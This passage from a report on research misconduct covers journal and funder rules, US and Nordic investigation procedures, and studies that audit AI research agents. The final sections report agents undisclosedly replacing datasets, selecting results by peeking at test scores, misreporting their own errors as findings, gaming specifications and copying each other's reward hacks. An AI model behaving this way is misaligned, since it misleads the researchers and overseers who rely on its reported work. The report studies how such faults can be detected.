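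Other venues limit submissions differently. For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows each author at most one paper that has no author qualified to review. About 20% of submissions to the 2026 conference had no qualified author. The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART, 2026) began a trial cap on submissions in July, after they grew from about 50 a month in autumn 2023 to 119 in April 2026. Its editors attribute much of the growth to generative AI.

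Submission caps avoid false accusations, but they burden productive honest authors as much as careless ones. They also don't stop someone from submitting a single fabricated paper.

### Why retraction takes longer

Journals can refuse a submission more easily than they can retract a published paper, because other researchers may already have relied on the paper and a retraction notice stays attached to the authors' names. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation for editors and publishers whose advice many journals follow, has separate procedures for submitted and published manuscripts.

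If someone suspects fabricated data, COPE advises the editor to ask the authors for an explanation and, where necessary, the raw data. If their answer is unsatisfactory, the editor asks the authors' institution to investigate. In the meantime, the journal can publish an expression of concern, a notice warning readers about the paper.

Much of the delay arises because only the institution can seize records and only the journal can retract the paper. If the authors stall or the institution investigates in private, the editor may wait a long time. Journals can also cause delays themselves, as the *American Economic Review* did with Giorcelli's article and *Bioengineered* did with its backlog of suspect papers.

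An editor can retract a paper without proving misconduct, because COPE regards retraction mainly as a way to correct the literature. TMLR, which follows COPE's procedures, can retract a paper whose findings are unreliable, whether the cause was misconduct or honest error. It can also retract for plagiarism, earlier publication of the same findings or unethical research. If the editors establish misconduct, they may also inform the authors' institution and funders, issue a warning or bar the offender from submitting for a fixed period.

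These grounds for retraction fit invented data much better than undisclosed AI writing. If the measurements are correct, an author's false denial of AI use does not make the findings unreliable, and the text need not be plagiarised. A publisher can still treat undeclared AI use as reason enough, as IOP Publishing did with the *Physica Scripta* paper whose authors admitted using ChatGPT.

### What funders can withhold

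In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued notice NOT-OD-25-132, which limits each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year. NIH also refuses applications if AI substantially developed all or part of them, because it does not regard them as the applicants' original ideas.

If NIH discovers the AI use only after awarding a grant, the consequences are more serious. It can refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) and act against the grant at the same time. It can disallow costs, which the institution then has to pay itself, and it can suspend or end the grant. NIH need not wait for a finding of misconduct, but a laboratory that loses its money may have to dismiss staff. By the reasoning at the start of this section, NIH should want much better evidence here than when it refuses an application.

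In their May 2026 reminder, NIH and ORI staff link the cap to the rising number of AI-generated applications. They accept AI help for limited parts of an application, and advise researchers to describe the tools they used and check every reference. They may examine an application as possible misconduct if, for example, it was generated entirely by AI, including by AI agents, and contains incorrect, misleading or copied information. They do not plan to object when researchers use AI responsibly.

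Neither the notice nor the reminder sets a measurable threshold for "substantially developed". A scientist who dictates a detailed plan to a chatbot and has it write the text could reasonably say that the ideas are original, but NIH might not agree. Dated notes and drafts would help, as version histories did for NeurIPS authors who had them.

The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main funder of university research, said in September 2023 that it would count the use of generative AI neither for nor against applicants when deciding on proposals. It asked researchers to disclose such use when publishing their results, and it barred reviewers from using generative AI to prepare their assessments because proposals are confidential. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also bars its reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques.

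Under its approach, the DFG does not have to find out who wrote a proposal, so it cannot wrongly accuse an applicant of using AI. The approach relies on reviewers to recognise a poor plan in polished prose, and it does not by itself stop one person from submitting dozens of proposals. NIH's limit of six prevents this, and a funder could adopt such a limit without any rule on who writes the text.

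## How integrity offices and national boards decide guilt

Researchers may lose their jobs, degrees or access to public funding if a university or national board finds them guilty of misconduct. These bodies therefore follow written rules on what they must prove and how certain they must be.

42 CFR Part 93, revised in 2024, sets the US rules for handling misconduct in research funded by the Public Health Service, including NIH grants. The university that employs the researcher investigates first. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reviews the university's work and can make its own federal finding.

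### A US case from complaint to appeal

Suppose a technician tells her university that a professor's NIH-funded paper reports results from 40 mice, although the laboratory bought only 24. The university's research integrity officer first assesses whether the allegation falls within the definition of research misconduct, whether it concerns research that Part 93 covers, and whether it is credible and specific enough to point to potential evidence. The technician's complaint meets all three criteria, since purchase records can confirm or refute it. A complaint that the professor "makes things up" would probably fail the third.

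The university has to open an inquiry if an allegation meets the criteria. Otherwise, the officer must record the reasons in enough detail for ORI to check them later.

The university then secures the evidence, if possible by the time the professor learns of the complaint. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025) lists possible evidence, from forensic copies of hard drives and laboratory notebooks to orders placed with outside facilities. ORI prefers original files with their metadata to screenshots, because a discrepancy between a source file and the published figure may be a sign of falsification. For laboratory and clinical studies, the university should collect an audit trail of the whole study, so that a reviewer can trace a questioned figure back to the source data. The university also records who holds each item and where, and keeps everything for at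 least seven years after the case ends.

During the inquiry, which should take no more than 90 days, the university gathers preliminary information and decides whether the allegation warrants a full investigation. The purchase records would probably be enough to justify one, but they wouldn't establish guilt, because the 16 missing mice might have come from a colleague's colony.

A committee with relevant expertise then investigates, normally within 180 days. It examines the records, interviews the professor and the witnesses, and lets the professor comment on a draft of its report. The final report includes all interview transcripts. If the committee recommends a finding, it must name the person responsible, classify the act as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and state whether the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It must also identify any publications that need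 correction or retraction. If it recommends no finding, it must explain why in detail.

A senior official decides for the university, which then sends its record to ORI. ORI may request more evidence, tell the university to correct deficiencies, or make its own finding. The professor can contest a federal finding before an administrative law judge. Since the 2024 revision, the judge normally reviews the existing record to see whether ORI's conclusions are reasonable and free of material error. A respondent who wants to challenge a forensic report should therefore do so while the university is still compiling that record.

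Until the university reaches its final decision, it may identify the people involved only to those who need to know, such as co-authors or the journal. But the confidentiality rule does not stop it from acknowledging that published data may be unreliable. The university can therefore warn a doctor who relies on the mouse study about its data long before anyone decides whether the professor cheated.

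### Three elements and one standard of proof

The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists three requirements for a finding of misconduct: the conduct departed significantly from accepted practice, the person acted at least recklessly, and a preponderance of the evidence proves the allegation, meaning it is more likely than not true.

The university or the government bears the burden of proof. The NeurIPS chairs put that burden on submitters when they asked them to document their own writing of suspect papers. Under Part 93, a professor who says nothing must be cleared if the evidence for and against misconduct is equally strong. Respondents must still prove, to the same standard, any affirmative defence they raise and any mitigating circumstances that might reduce the sanctions.

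The committee must also give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error. Under the Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error Guidance* (2025), relevant considerations include whether other researchers could easily have made the same mistake in the circumstances, and whether the respondent took reasonable steps to correct the data or check their accuracy. The guidance also covers the situation where a respondent readily admits the mistake but does not try to explain how it happened.

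"More likely than not" sounds undemanding, but a finding combines several uncertain facts. In the mouse case, the probability of guilt is:

P(guilty) = P(data are false) × P(professor altered them | data are false) × P(at least reckless | professor altered them)

Suppose the committee estimates these at 95%, 80% and 60%. Each is above 50%, but their product is about 46%. American civil courts usually apply the standard to each element separately. A committee that did the same could find against a professor who, by its own estimates, was slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. A careful committee would also consider the combined probability.

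The weak point in a case is often the proof of who did it. The data file in the car insurance study, for instance, could not show who had tampered with the mileages. To establish this in the mouse case, the committee would need login records, dated versions of the data file or witnesses. This is why universities try to secure the computers before anyone can alter or delete the evidence.

### When missing records count

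Schön and LaCour both said they had deleted their data. Part 93 allows a university to treat missing records as evidence of misconduct in two situations:

- **Destruction.** The university proves, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the respondent intentionally or knowingly destroyed records of the questioned research after learning of the allegations.
- **Refusal.** The respondent claims to have the records but refuses to provide them when asked.

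A deletion like Schön's would therefore count only if the university could show that it happened after he knew of the allegations. Careless record-keeping doesn't count. The committee can still rely on other evidence, as the Bell Labs committee did with the processed data in Schön's old drafts.

The previous version of the rule, from 2005, also let a university hold missing records against a researcher who had the opportunity to keep them but intentionally, knowingly or recklessly failed to do so, if this departed significantly from accepted practice. The new version is fairer to people whose files were lost in an office move ten years ago. It is also easier to exploit, because neither heading covers a fabricator who never creates any records or deletes them before anyone complains.

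If a researcher's settings delete all chatbot conversations after 30 days, the evidence may be gone before the first complaint, and the university can't treat the loss as evidence of guilt. A researcher who admits having the chats but refuses to share them is worse off than one who says there are none. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, from Ankura, a consultancy that advises institutions, points out that such evidence may be scattered across personal devices, browser sessions and outside companies' servers. It advises universities to decide in advance when to preserve prompts, outputs, uploaded files and information about the model.

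### The Imanishi-Kari case

Investigators can reach the wrong conclusion even when notebooks are well preserved. In 1986 the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four colleagues reported in a *Cell* paper that adding an antibody gene to mice changed which of their own antibody genes the mice used. Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory at MIT, came across notebook pages that seemed to contradict the paper. Early reviews found errors but no misconduct.

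A congressional subcommittee then took up the case and had the US Secret Service examine the notebooks. Its forgery experts focused on the paper strips printed by radiation counters during the experiments. They compared the paper, ink and type on Imanishi-Kari's strips with those in other scientists' notebooks and concluded that some of hers were not printed on the dates she had given. Government statisticians also argued that the digits in some of her handwritten counts did not look like those of real measurements.

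In 1994 the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) found the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari guilty on 19 charges and proposed barring her from federal research funding for ten years. She appealed, and a three-member panel of the health department's appeals board reheard the evidence over several weeks. In June 1996 the panel ruled that ORI had not proved any of the charges by a preponderance of the evidence.

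The panel rejected the forensic evidence for several reasons. The examiners could compare Imanishi-Kari's strips only with those that happened to survive in other notebooks, so failing to find a match for a given date did not show that a strip came from another time. Imanishi-Kari had also never claimed to keep a tidy daily record. She had assembled parts of the notebooks later from loose sheets, and a page with the wrong date could still contain real measurements. She would also have had little reason to forge some of the disputed data, which did little to support the paper. The panel thought the statistical argument depended on assumptions ORI had not established about how she had recorded her counts.

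The panel criticised the *Cell* article for its many errors and held the co-authors responsible for them too. After ten years of dispute, the researcher was cleared of misconduct, but readers still had reason to treat the paper with care.

The forensic experts had measured real features of the strips, but they had no reliable way to infer from those features that Imanishi-Kari had made up data. An investigator who relies on an AI text detector faces a similar problem. Imanishi-Kari could expose the weakness of the inference at a full hearing with her own experts. Under the current rules, which usually confine the judge to the record, she would have had to make most of that case much earlier.

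### The AI guidance of August 2026

On 14 August 2026 the Office of Research Integrity released guidance for misconduct cases that involve generative AI. The guidance created no new offence and did not change the three elements or the burden of proof.

A detector's output cannot be the sole basis for a finding. According to Ankura's account, committees may use it as a lead but must examine the full evidence and determine whether the researchers did the work as they reported it. If AI is central to the case, the committee may benefit from a member who understands it. The guidance does not set a minimum accuracy for detectors. A complaint based only on a detector score might be dismissed at the initial assessment, because writing with AI is not in itself research misconduct.

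ORI also warns that plagiarism software may miss copied material in AI-generated text. A model can rephrase another scientist's idea so thoroughly that no string of words matches. A committee would then need an expert in the field to compare the ideas.

Disclosure helps but does not always protect a researcher. If a researcher used a model to fill in data for missing patients and the field does not accept that practice, describing it in the methods section may not prevent a finding of misconduct.

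An invented citation counts as fabrication only where references are themselves data or results. For example, in a review that counts how many studies found a drug effective, a non-existent study changes the count. Even then, a finding of misconduct requires that the author acted at least recklessly.

Committees must decide whether a use of AI departed significantly from accepted practice. This long-standing test may be the hardest part of the guidance to apply, because many fields have no settled practice for AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi found no agreement among computer scientists even on disclosure. ORI does not require universities to have policies on generative AI, but notes that such policies, and those of funding agencies, may help committees. Breaking a university's AI policy is not automatically research misconduct. Part 93 also excludes disputes over authorship credit, so a complaint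 that a chatbot did most of the writing should go to the journal or be handled under the university's publication rules.

### Invented references before the Nordic boards

National bodies in Denmark, Sweden and Norway have already ruled on invented references, reaching different outcomes in cases that look much alike.

| Case | What was at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Danish research application, February 2025 | Eight AI-invented references | Fabrication, but no misconduct |
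| Hans Bonde, Denmark, May 2025 | Ten fictitious passages and references in a manuscript | Misconduct; he has asked the board to reopen the case |
| Doctoral thesis at Lund University, Sweden | 14 invented references | Misconduct; the author keeps the title |
| Virginia Dignum, Sweden, 2026 | Alleged hallucinated references in a book | Dismissed |
| Two Norwegian articles, March 2026 | Six references to works that do not exist | Local finding of misconduct overturned |

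#### Are references data?

Danish law defines fabrication as undisclosed construction of data or substitution with fictitious data. The Danish board, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, notes in one of its decisions that lawmakers modeled their definitions on the American ones. But the board reads "data" more broadly than ORI does and has applied it to references in an application and in the introduction to a manuscript.

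Bonde's request to reopen his case challenges this reading. It relies on a 36-page opinion by Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, who argues that data are the material a researcher studies, such as measurements or historical sources, so background literature would not count. Thomas Riis, a professor in the same faculty, told the University Post that the preparatory works to the law call for a broad interpretation, and that he finds it hard to see why fictitious sources should fall outside it. Nielsen's definition is closer to ORI's and to how most scientists use the word. But the history of the Danish law supports Riis, and the Danish board has to apply that law.

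Norway's national commission avoided the dispute over the word "data". Norwegian preparatory works extend fabrication to invented "descriptions" and "information", so fictitious references can count as fabrication without being data. Granskingsutvalget's *Uttalelse i klagesak* (2026) distinguishes the core of the concept, invented data or information, from an outer zone that borders on carelessness. The commission placed an introduction's fictitious references in the outer zone and asked how much they affected the scholarship.

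#### Did they change anything?

The Norwegian case concerned a doctoral candidate in health and social sciences and the candidate's supervisor. Another college told their institution's library that it could not find six references, five in one article and one in another. The institution's faculty thought the breach fairly minor, but its ethics committee found both researchers guilty of misconduct. The committee considered the matter worse because the invented works were attributed to real scientists, which tied innocent people to the affair.

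On appeal, the commission examined how the authors had corrected the articles. They had dropped two of the references, because other sources supported the same claims, and replaced the other four with real works. Only one word of the text had to change. The introduction had therefore described existing research more or less correctly, and the commission found a breach of good citation practice but not a serious one. It would clearly have regarded the references as fabrication if the claims had had no basis in real literature or had distorted it. The commission recommended correcting the articles instead of retracting them, and Granskingsutvalget (2026) reached the same conclusion about the breach in a companion appeal.

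This is a good test because anyone with the corrected text can apply it. But authors who find real sources only after being caught can make an invented reference look harmless, and a large literature will contain support for almost any general remark.

Bonde's lawyer, Jonas Christoffersen, makes a similar argument. According to the University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* (2026), the manuscript was an English adaptation of an article Bonde had already published in Danish. The inventions were in the introduction and, by this account, did not affect the analysis or conclusions. Bonde withdrew the manuscript after the journal's editor noticed them, and it was never published. Christoffersen also cites a December 2025 decision in which the board found 38 instances of plagiarism in a doctoral thesis but no misconduct, partly because most were in a background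 chapter.

Bonde's best point is the comparison with the thesis, because the board considered the location of the fault in that case. The comparison with Norway helps him less. His manuscript contained made-up passages as well as references, and citing a real source does not fix a passage that the source doesn't support. One of the invented works was by "John Doe", which Christoffersen presents as a sign that the errors were too obvious to survive peer review. The author concedes that they were also obvious enough for him to notice.

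#### Who was at fault?

In the Danish application case, the board, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, found neither intent nor gross negligence because others had written the faulty sections and the researchers had followed the review guidelines. Its annual report, *Årsberetning 2025*, adds that an outside consultancy was responsible for the application, which did not disclose the use of AI.

Bonde had submitted his own manuscript. The board considered the number of inventions, his experience and the severe personal strain he had been under, but held that such strain should not normally count. Christoffersen objects that the board cannot judge how negligent a person was without considering that person's state, and that it never heard Bonde in person. Bonde has admitted a mistake but denies that it amounts to misconduct. In November 2025, the board rejected an earlier request to reopen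 the case because he had presented no new information. The new request contains fuller legal arguments but, as Christoffersen admits, no new facts.

The Norwegian commission also made no allowance for inexperience. The candidate had pointed to a divided work week and little contact with other doctoral students. The commission replied that everyone in an academic post must meet the same standards of accuracy, and it called the failure to notice the references negligent. It did not have to decide whether the negligence was gross, because it had already found that the breach was not serious.

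#### Did anyone have to prove AI use?

The researcher who wrote the Lund thesis denied using AI. *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*, a report in the student newspaper Lundagård, says that the false entries appeared only in the reference list and that the citations in the text were correct. The researcher blamed stress and reference software, and argued that mistakes confined to the list were neither forgery nor plagiarism. Sweden's national board still found misconduct. The researcher keeps the doctorate because the examiners had already approved the thesis.

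If software changed the reference list after the author had written the text, one would expect correct citations beside a corrupted list. A marketing student at Groningen told his examiners that his errors appeared when he asked ChatGPT to reorganise his references after writing, according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules*. But other software or hurried manual editing could produce the same pattern, so it can't show that the Lund author used a chatbot. In three rulings in summer 2026, the highest Dutch education court required institutions to have solid evidence before treating a student's AI use as fraud.

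The Norwegian candidate also denied using AI. The authors suggested that repeated revisions, translation or a language-editing firm might have caused the errors. The firm replied that it was careful about changing references and delivered all its edits as tracked changes. The local committee disbelieved the authors and thought it clearly more probable than not that AI was the cause, but the national commission did not consider any cause established. The commission was right not to guess, because Norwegian rules require a *clear* preponderance of probability for the facts behind a misconduct finding, which is a higher standard than the American one.

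The boards could decide both cases without establishing whether anyone had used AI. Citing a work that does not exist is a fault whether a person or an AI produced the reference, and the author has the same duty to check it. Investigators who start from the faulty content have a fact they can prove, whereas starting from a suspicion of AI use may leave them with a denial they cannot refute.

The Swedish board dismissed the case against Virginia Dignum, who had blamed editing mistakes for the disputed references in her book *The AI Paradox*. Retraction Watch reports that critics had alleged other signs of AI use. The dismissal alone does not show whether each disputed reference is correct.

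A board may also lack jurisdiction. Universitetsläraren's *Expert opinion was partly AI-generated* (2026) describes a professor whose expert opinion contained AI-generated material with inaccuracies. The professor expressed regret, gave up the assignment and took no fee. The Swedish board declined to examine the complaint because it was outside the board's remit. The Danish board likewise rejected a complaint about a researcher's written statement because the statement was not a scientific product under the law. Both boards judge research, which excludes much of what researchers write, including opinions that affect other people's careers.

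### Caseload and delay

ORI publishes few findings. It released two in 2025 through mid-December, the fewest since at least 2006, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). It averages about ten a year, but released seven in 2016 and three in 2021. An archived staff page from March 2025 listed two dozen people, and the office had been through a period of federal job cuts. The number of findings is an imperfect measure of ORI's work because some investigations end without one and complex cases take longer, as former director Kathy Partin explained in 2016. Still, two is very few for an office that oversees research worth tens of billions of dollars.

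Sweden's board handles more cases relative to the size of the country. It received 32 reports of suspected misconduct in 2024, 13 from research organisations and 19 from individuals (Uppsala University's *Fewer research misconduct cases but recurrent patterns remain* (2025)). The board, Npof, found guilt in 11 decisions and cleared the accused in 16 (Npof's *Årlig rapport 2024*). It had received between 36 and 47 reports a year in earlier years, so there was no sign of a sharp rise up to 2024.

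Cases can take a long time even when there are few of them. One plagiarism complaint to the AAU Practice Committee (2026), which handles suspected breaches at Aalborg University in Denmark, took 337 days. The national board had the case for 270 of those days and found no misconduct. The university's committee then took the case back and decided that the first author had engaged in questionable research practice, a lesser category. The author had used data collected by master's students without asking for the students' consent or inviting them to work on the article. The committee referred another case to the national board because it felt it lacked the special expertise to judge whether someone had manipulated images.

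The Norwegian reference case took 13 months. The institution reached its finding in less than two months, and the appeal took most of the remaining time. In South Korea, the National Research Foundation cleared a university president of plagiarism after a three-year investigation, according to Retraction Watch. For someone who turns out to be innocent, the wait can itself be a punishment. Part 93 requires universities to make reasonable efforts to restore the reputation of people they clear, if those people ask.

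AI screening tools may lead to many more complaints. The law firm Choate warns in *Managing Research Integrity Workstreams and Constituencies in the AI Era* (2026) that they make it fairly easy for one person to file a large number in a short time. Choate sells advice to the institutions it is warning, but the arithmetic supports its claim. Bik and her co-authors found problematic image duplication in 3.8% of the papers they checked. At that rate, someone who ran image software over 10,000 papers could file about 380 complaints, nearly twelve times as many as Sweden's board received in a year.

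Many of these would be honest mistakes, but a US university could not set them aside for that reason or because it lacked staff. Part 93 requires it to assess every allegation promptly and to open an inquiry into each one that meets the three criteria. The university would then have to secure the notebooks and hard drives behind every figure, some of them many years old.

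## Checking research that AI systems carry out

An AI system that runs experiments can save every command and result as it works. If somebody keeps this log and hands it over, an investigator could have a better record than old notebooks provide. The paper is a poor substitute for the log because many faults in AI-conducted research arise in steps that a paper leaves out.

### From a question to a paper

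*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the work of an AI research system into four stages: forming a hypothesis, running experiments, writing a paper and reviewing it. The user may supply only a short description of the task.

Suppose a company asks an AI system to develop a better spam filter. The system reads earlier papers and proposes a method, which may be somebody else's under a new name. It then chooses benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods, and almost any filter will score well on an easy one.

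The system trains the filter on some messages and tests it on others. If test messages get into the training data, an error known as data leakage, the filter can memorise the answers and will do worse on new mail than the paper reports. Accuracy can also be a misleading metric. If 5% of messages are spam, a filter that lets everything through is 95% accurate but catches no spam.

Selective reporting is harder to notice because every number in the paper may be real. Suppose the system tries 20 filters, each of which would be right 90% of the time in the long run. On a test set of *n* messages, the measured accuracy of a filter with true accuracy *a* varies by chance, with a standard deviation of:

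√(*a* × (1 − *a*) / *n*)

For *a* = 0.9 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points. If a system tests 20 equally good filters and reports only the best result, that result will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 91.8%, assuming the results are independent. People also report only their best results, but a system can try 20 filters in an afternoon.

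Finally, the model that writes the paper may report a number that no run produced, or describe an experiment that the system planned but never ran. Anyone with the logs could detect this by looking for the run. Without the logs, an examiner must rely on statistical tests for invented data, and a capable model can invent data that passes them.

### Four planted tests

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can produce a paper from a prompt without human help. The systems' language models might have seen the answers to any existing task during training, so the researchers made up a new one. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determined whether the row counted as correct. The systems had to develop a program to tell correct rows from incorrect ones.

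In the first test, each system had to choose four of 20 benchmark datasets, which had random names and were listed in random order with the best previous score beside each. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored the scores and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty when the researchers hid the previous scores, but when they showed the scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level.

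To test for data leakage, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set. Even a perfect program would agree with only 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher score would mean that the system had seen the test labels or had used different data. Neither system looked at the test labels, but The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. The logs showed that it had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and the resulting papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither. If a person had replaced the data without disclosing it, a misconduct committee would have to consider falsification.

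The third test offered two equally valid metrics and added errors that lowered one of them. A system that cherry-picked would report only the higher one. In all 20 runs where the prompt listed the shape-based metric first, Agent Laboratory reported that metric, including the ten where it was the lower of the two. Choosing a metric by its place in the prompt is careless, but it isn't cherry-picking. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both metrics, though in many runs it substituted measures of its own.

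The last test was about selective reporting, and both systems failed it. Researchers normally choose between methods using training and validation data, and keep the test data for a single final measurement. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the top candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score and the bottom candidate had the best. The AI Scientist v2 picked the top candidate in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it, while its picks of the bottom candidate rose from 0% to 49%. Agent Laboratory picked the top candidate in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it.

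This is a design fault, because the part of each system that scores candidates can see the test results. A developer could fix it by withholding those results until the system has made its choice. Both systems also ran on models that are now well out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but researchers can repeat the tests on any system.

### What the paper conceals

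Luo and colleagues then tested how well a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot the four faults. They used no human reviewers. For each fault, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code added. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code | False positive rate with logs and code |
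|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

The researchers had planted some of the faults by hand. For data leakage, they describe altering the code and the logs but not the paper, so a reviewer with only the paper had little chance of detecting it. Real leakage is often just as hard to detect from the paper alone. A system that tried 20 filters and reports the best one can produce exactly the same paper as a system that tried only one that happened to work well. A stronger model would probably make better use of the logs, but it could not recover information that a paper does not contain. Carlisle likewise found far more false data in clinical trials once he had the spreadsheets.

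A false positive rate of 30% is too high to base an accusation on. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a given fault, the classifier would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the other 900, so only 22% of its flags would be right. If it checked a sound project for all four faults and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm 77% of the time. But a flag that comes with logs and code is much easier to check than a text detector's score, because the classifier has to explain its verdict and a person can look up the line of code it cites.

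Many automated reviewers still see only the manuscript. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes one, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, that reads the PDF, scores its soundness and recommends acceptance or rejection. Such scores can also be too generous. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) reports that automated reviewers gave the papers its system produced an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them about 3.8, two points below the average accepted paper at NeurIPS.

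### Copied ideas

A research system can also take its central idea from an existing paper without credit. Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2024 that experts judged AI-written research proposals to be more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, suspected that those experts had not been looking for copying. They asked 13 specialists in language technology to assume a document was plagiarised and search for its source.

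The specialists examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals, four that Si's group had published as examples, and ten papers by the first version of The AI Scientist. They gave a 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 if a large part of it came from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers who had published the supposed sources. Twelve documents (24%) kept a score of 4 or 5 after those researchers confirmed the match. The total was 18 (36%) including cases in which the researchers could not be reached.

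One of the published examples proposed "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to estimate how far to trust a language model's answer. Its steps corresponded one to one with those in a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues. The proposal called that paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Lin and colleagues confirmed the match.

Software did badly at finding such sources. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and tested several tools on them:

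| Method | Share of copies it recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the source paper supplied | 89% |
| GPT-4o with a literature search | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a literature search | 51.3% |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system | 0 of 36 |
| Turnitin, commercial plagiarism software | 0 of 36 |

With only 36 attempts, Turnitin's true detection rate could be as high as 8%, which would still be too low to be useful. This supports ORI's warning about plagiarism software. The models recognised most copies when given both documents, so the difficulty is finding the source among millions of papers. The test set contained only copies, so it doesn't show how often any of these methods would wrongly flag an original proposal as copied.

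The 24% figure may be too high. People told to find plagiarism may find too much of it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score by at least two points. Those authors may also be inclined to see their own influence. More importantly, nobody searched a set of human-written proposals with the same suspicion, so the study can't show that AI systems copy more than people do. It does show that an expert who isn't looking for a source can easily miss one.

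Copying an idea without credit wrongs its original author, but it does not necessarily make the result unreliable. A method that another group has already tested may well be more likely to work than a new one.

### Honest records and wrong conclusions

The agents of 2026 are far more capable than the systems Luo and colleagues tested. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, as if reviewing them for a conference. One paper got a 2 and the other got a 1.

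Kirgis and colleagues read the raw exchanges with the model and all the code the agents had saved. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped attractive claims when a test contradicted them, and supplied a script to reproduce every result. The papers failed instead because the agents had rejected promising ideas after small tests on handpicked or artificial data and then presented these failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed.

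The provenance of both papers was very well documented, but their conclusions were still not worth relying on. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions using their own approach, which may have made them harsher. But the agents' own simulated reviewer never recommended acceptance either, in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded to it by adding caveats.

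The research group Epoch AI has found similar errors of judgement by testing models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

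Nothing in that result was invented, and rerunning the experiment with the same settings would presumably reproduce it. A reader would need to see both the limit and the empty outputs to recognise the mistake.

Newer models did not solve the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, and none met the standard for an employee. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own research.

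In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. An overseer therefore can't infer from a competent design that the other judgements behind a study were equally good.

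### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents sometimes cheat. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which Anthropic's model Fable tried to beat the human record for training an image classifier. Fable found a real improvement that cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds. It also engaged, both knowingly and unknowingly, in specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. People had to regrade its solution to separate the real gain from the gaming.

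Many systems now divide a project among several agents that read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what happens when one agent in such a group cheats. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty and always rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

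In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record, even though it was nearly always labeled as rejected.

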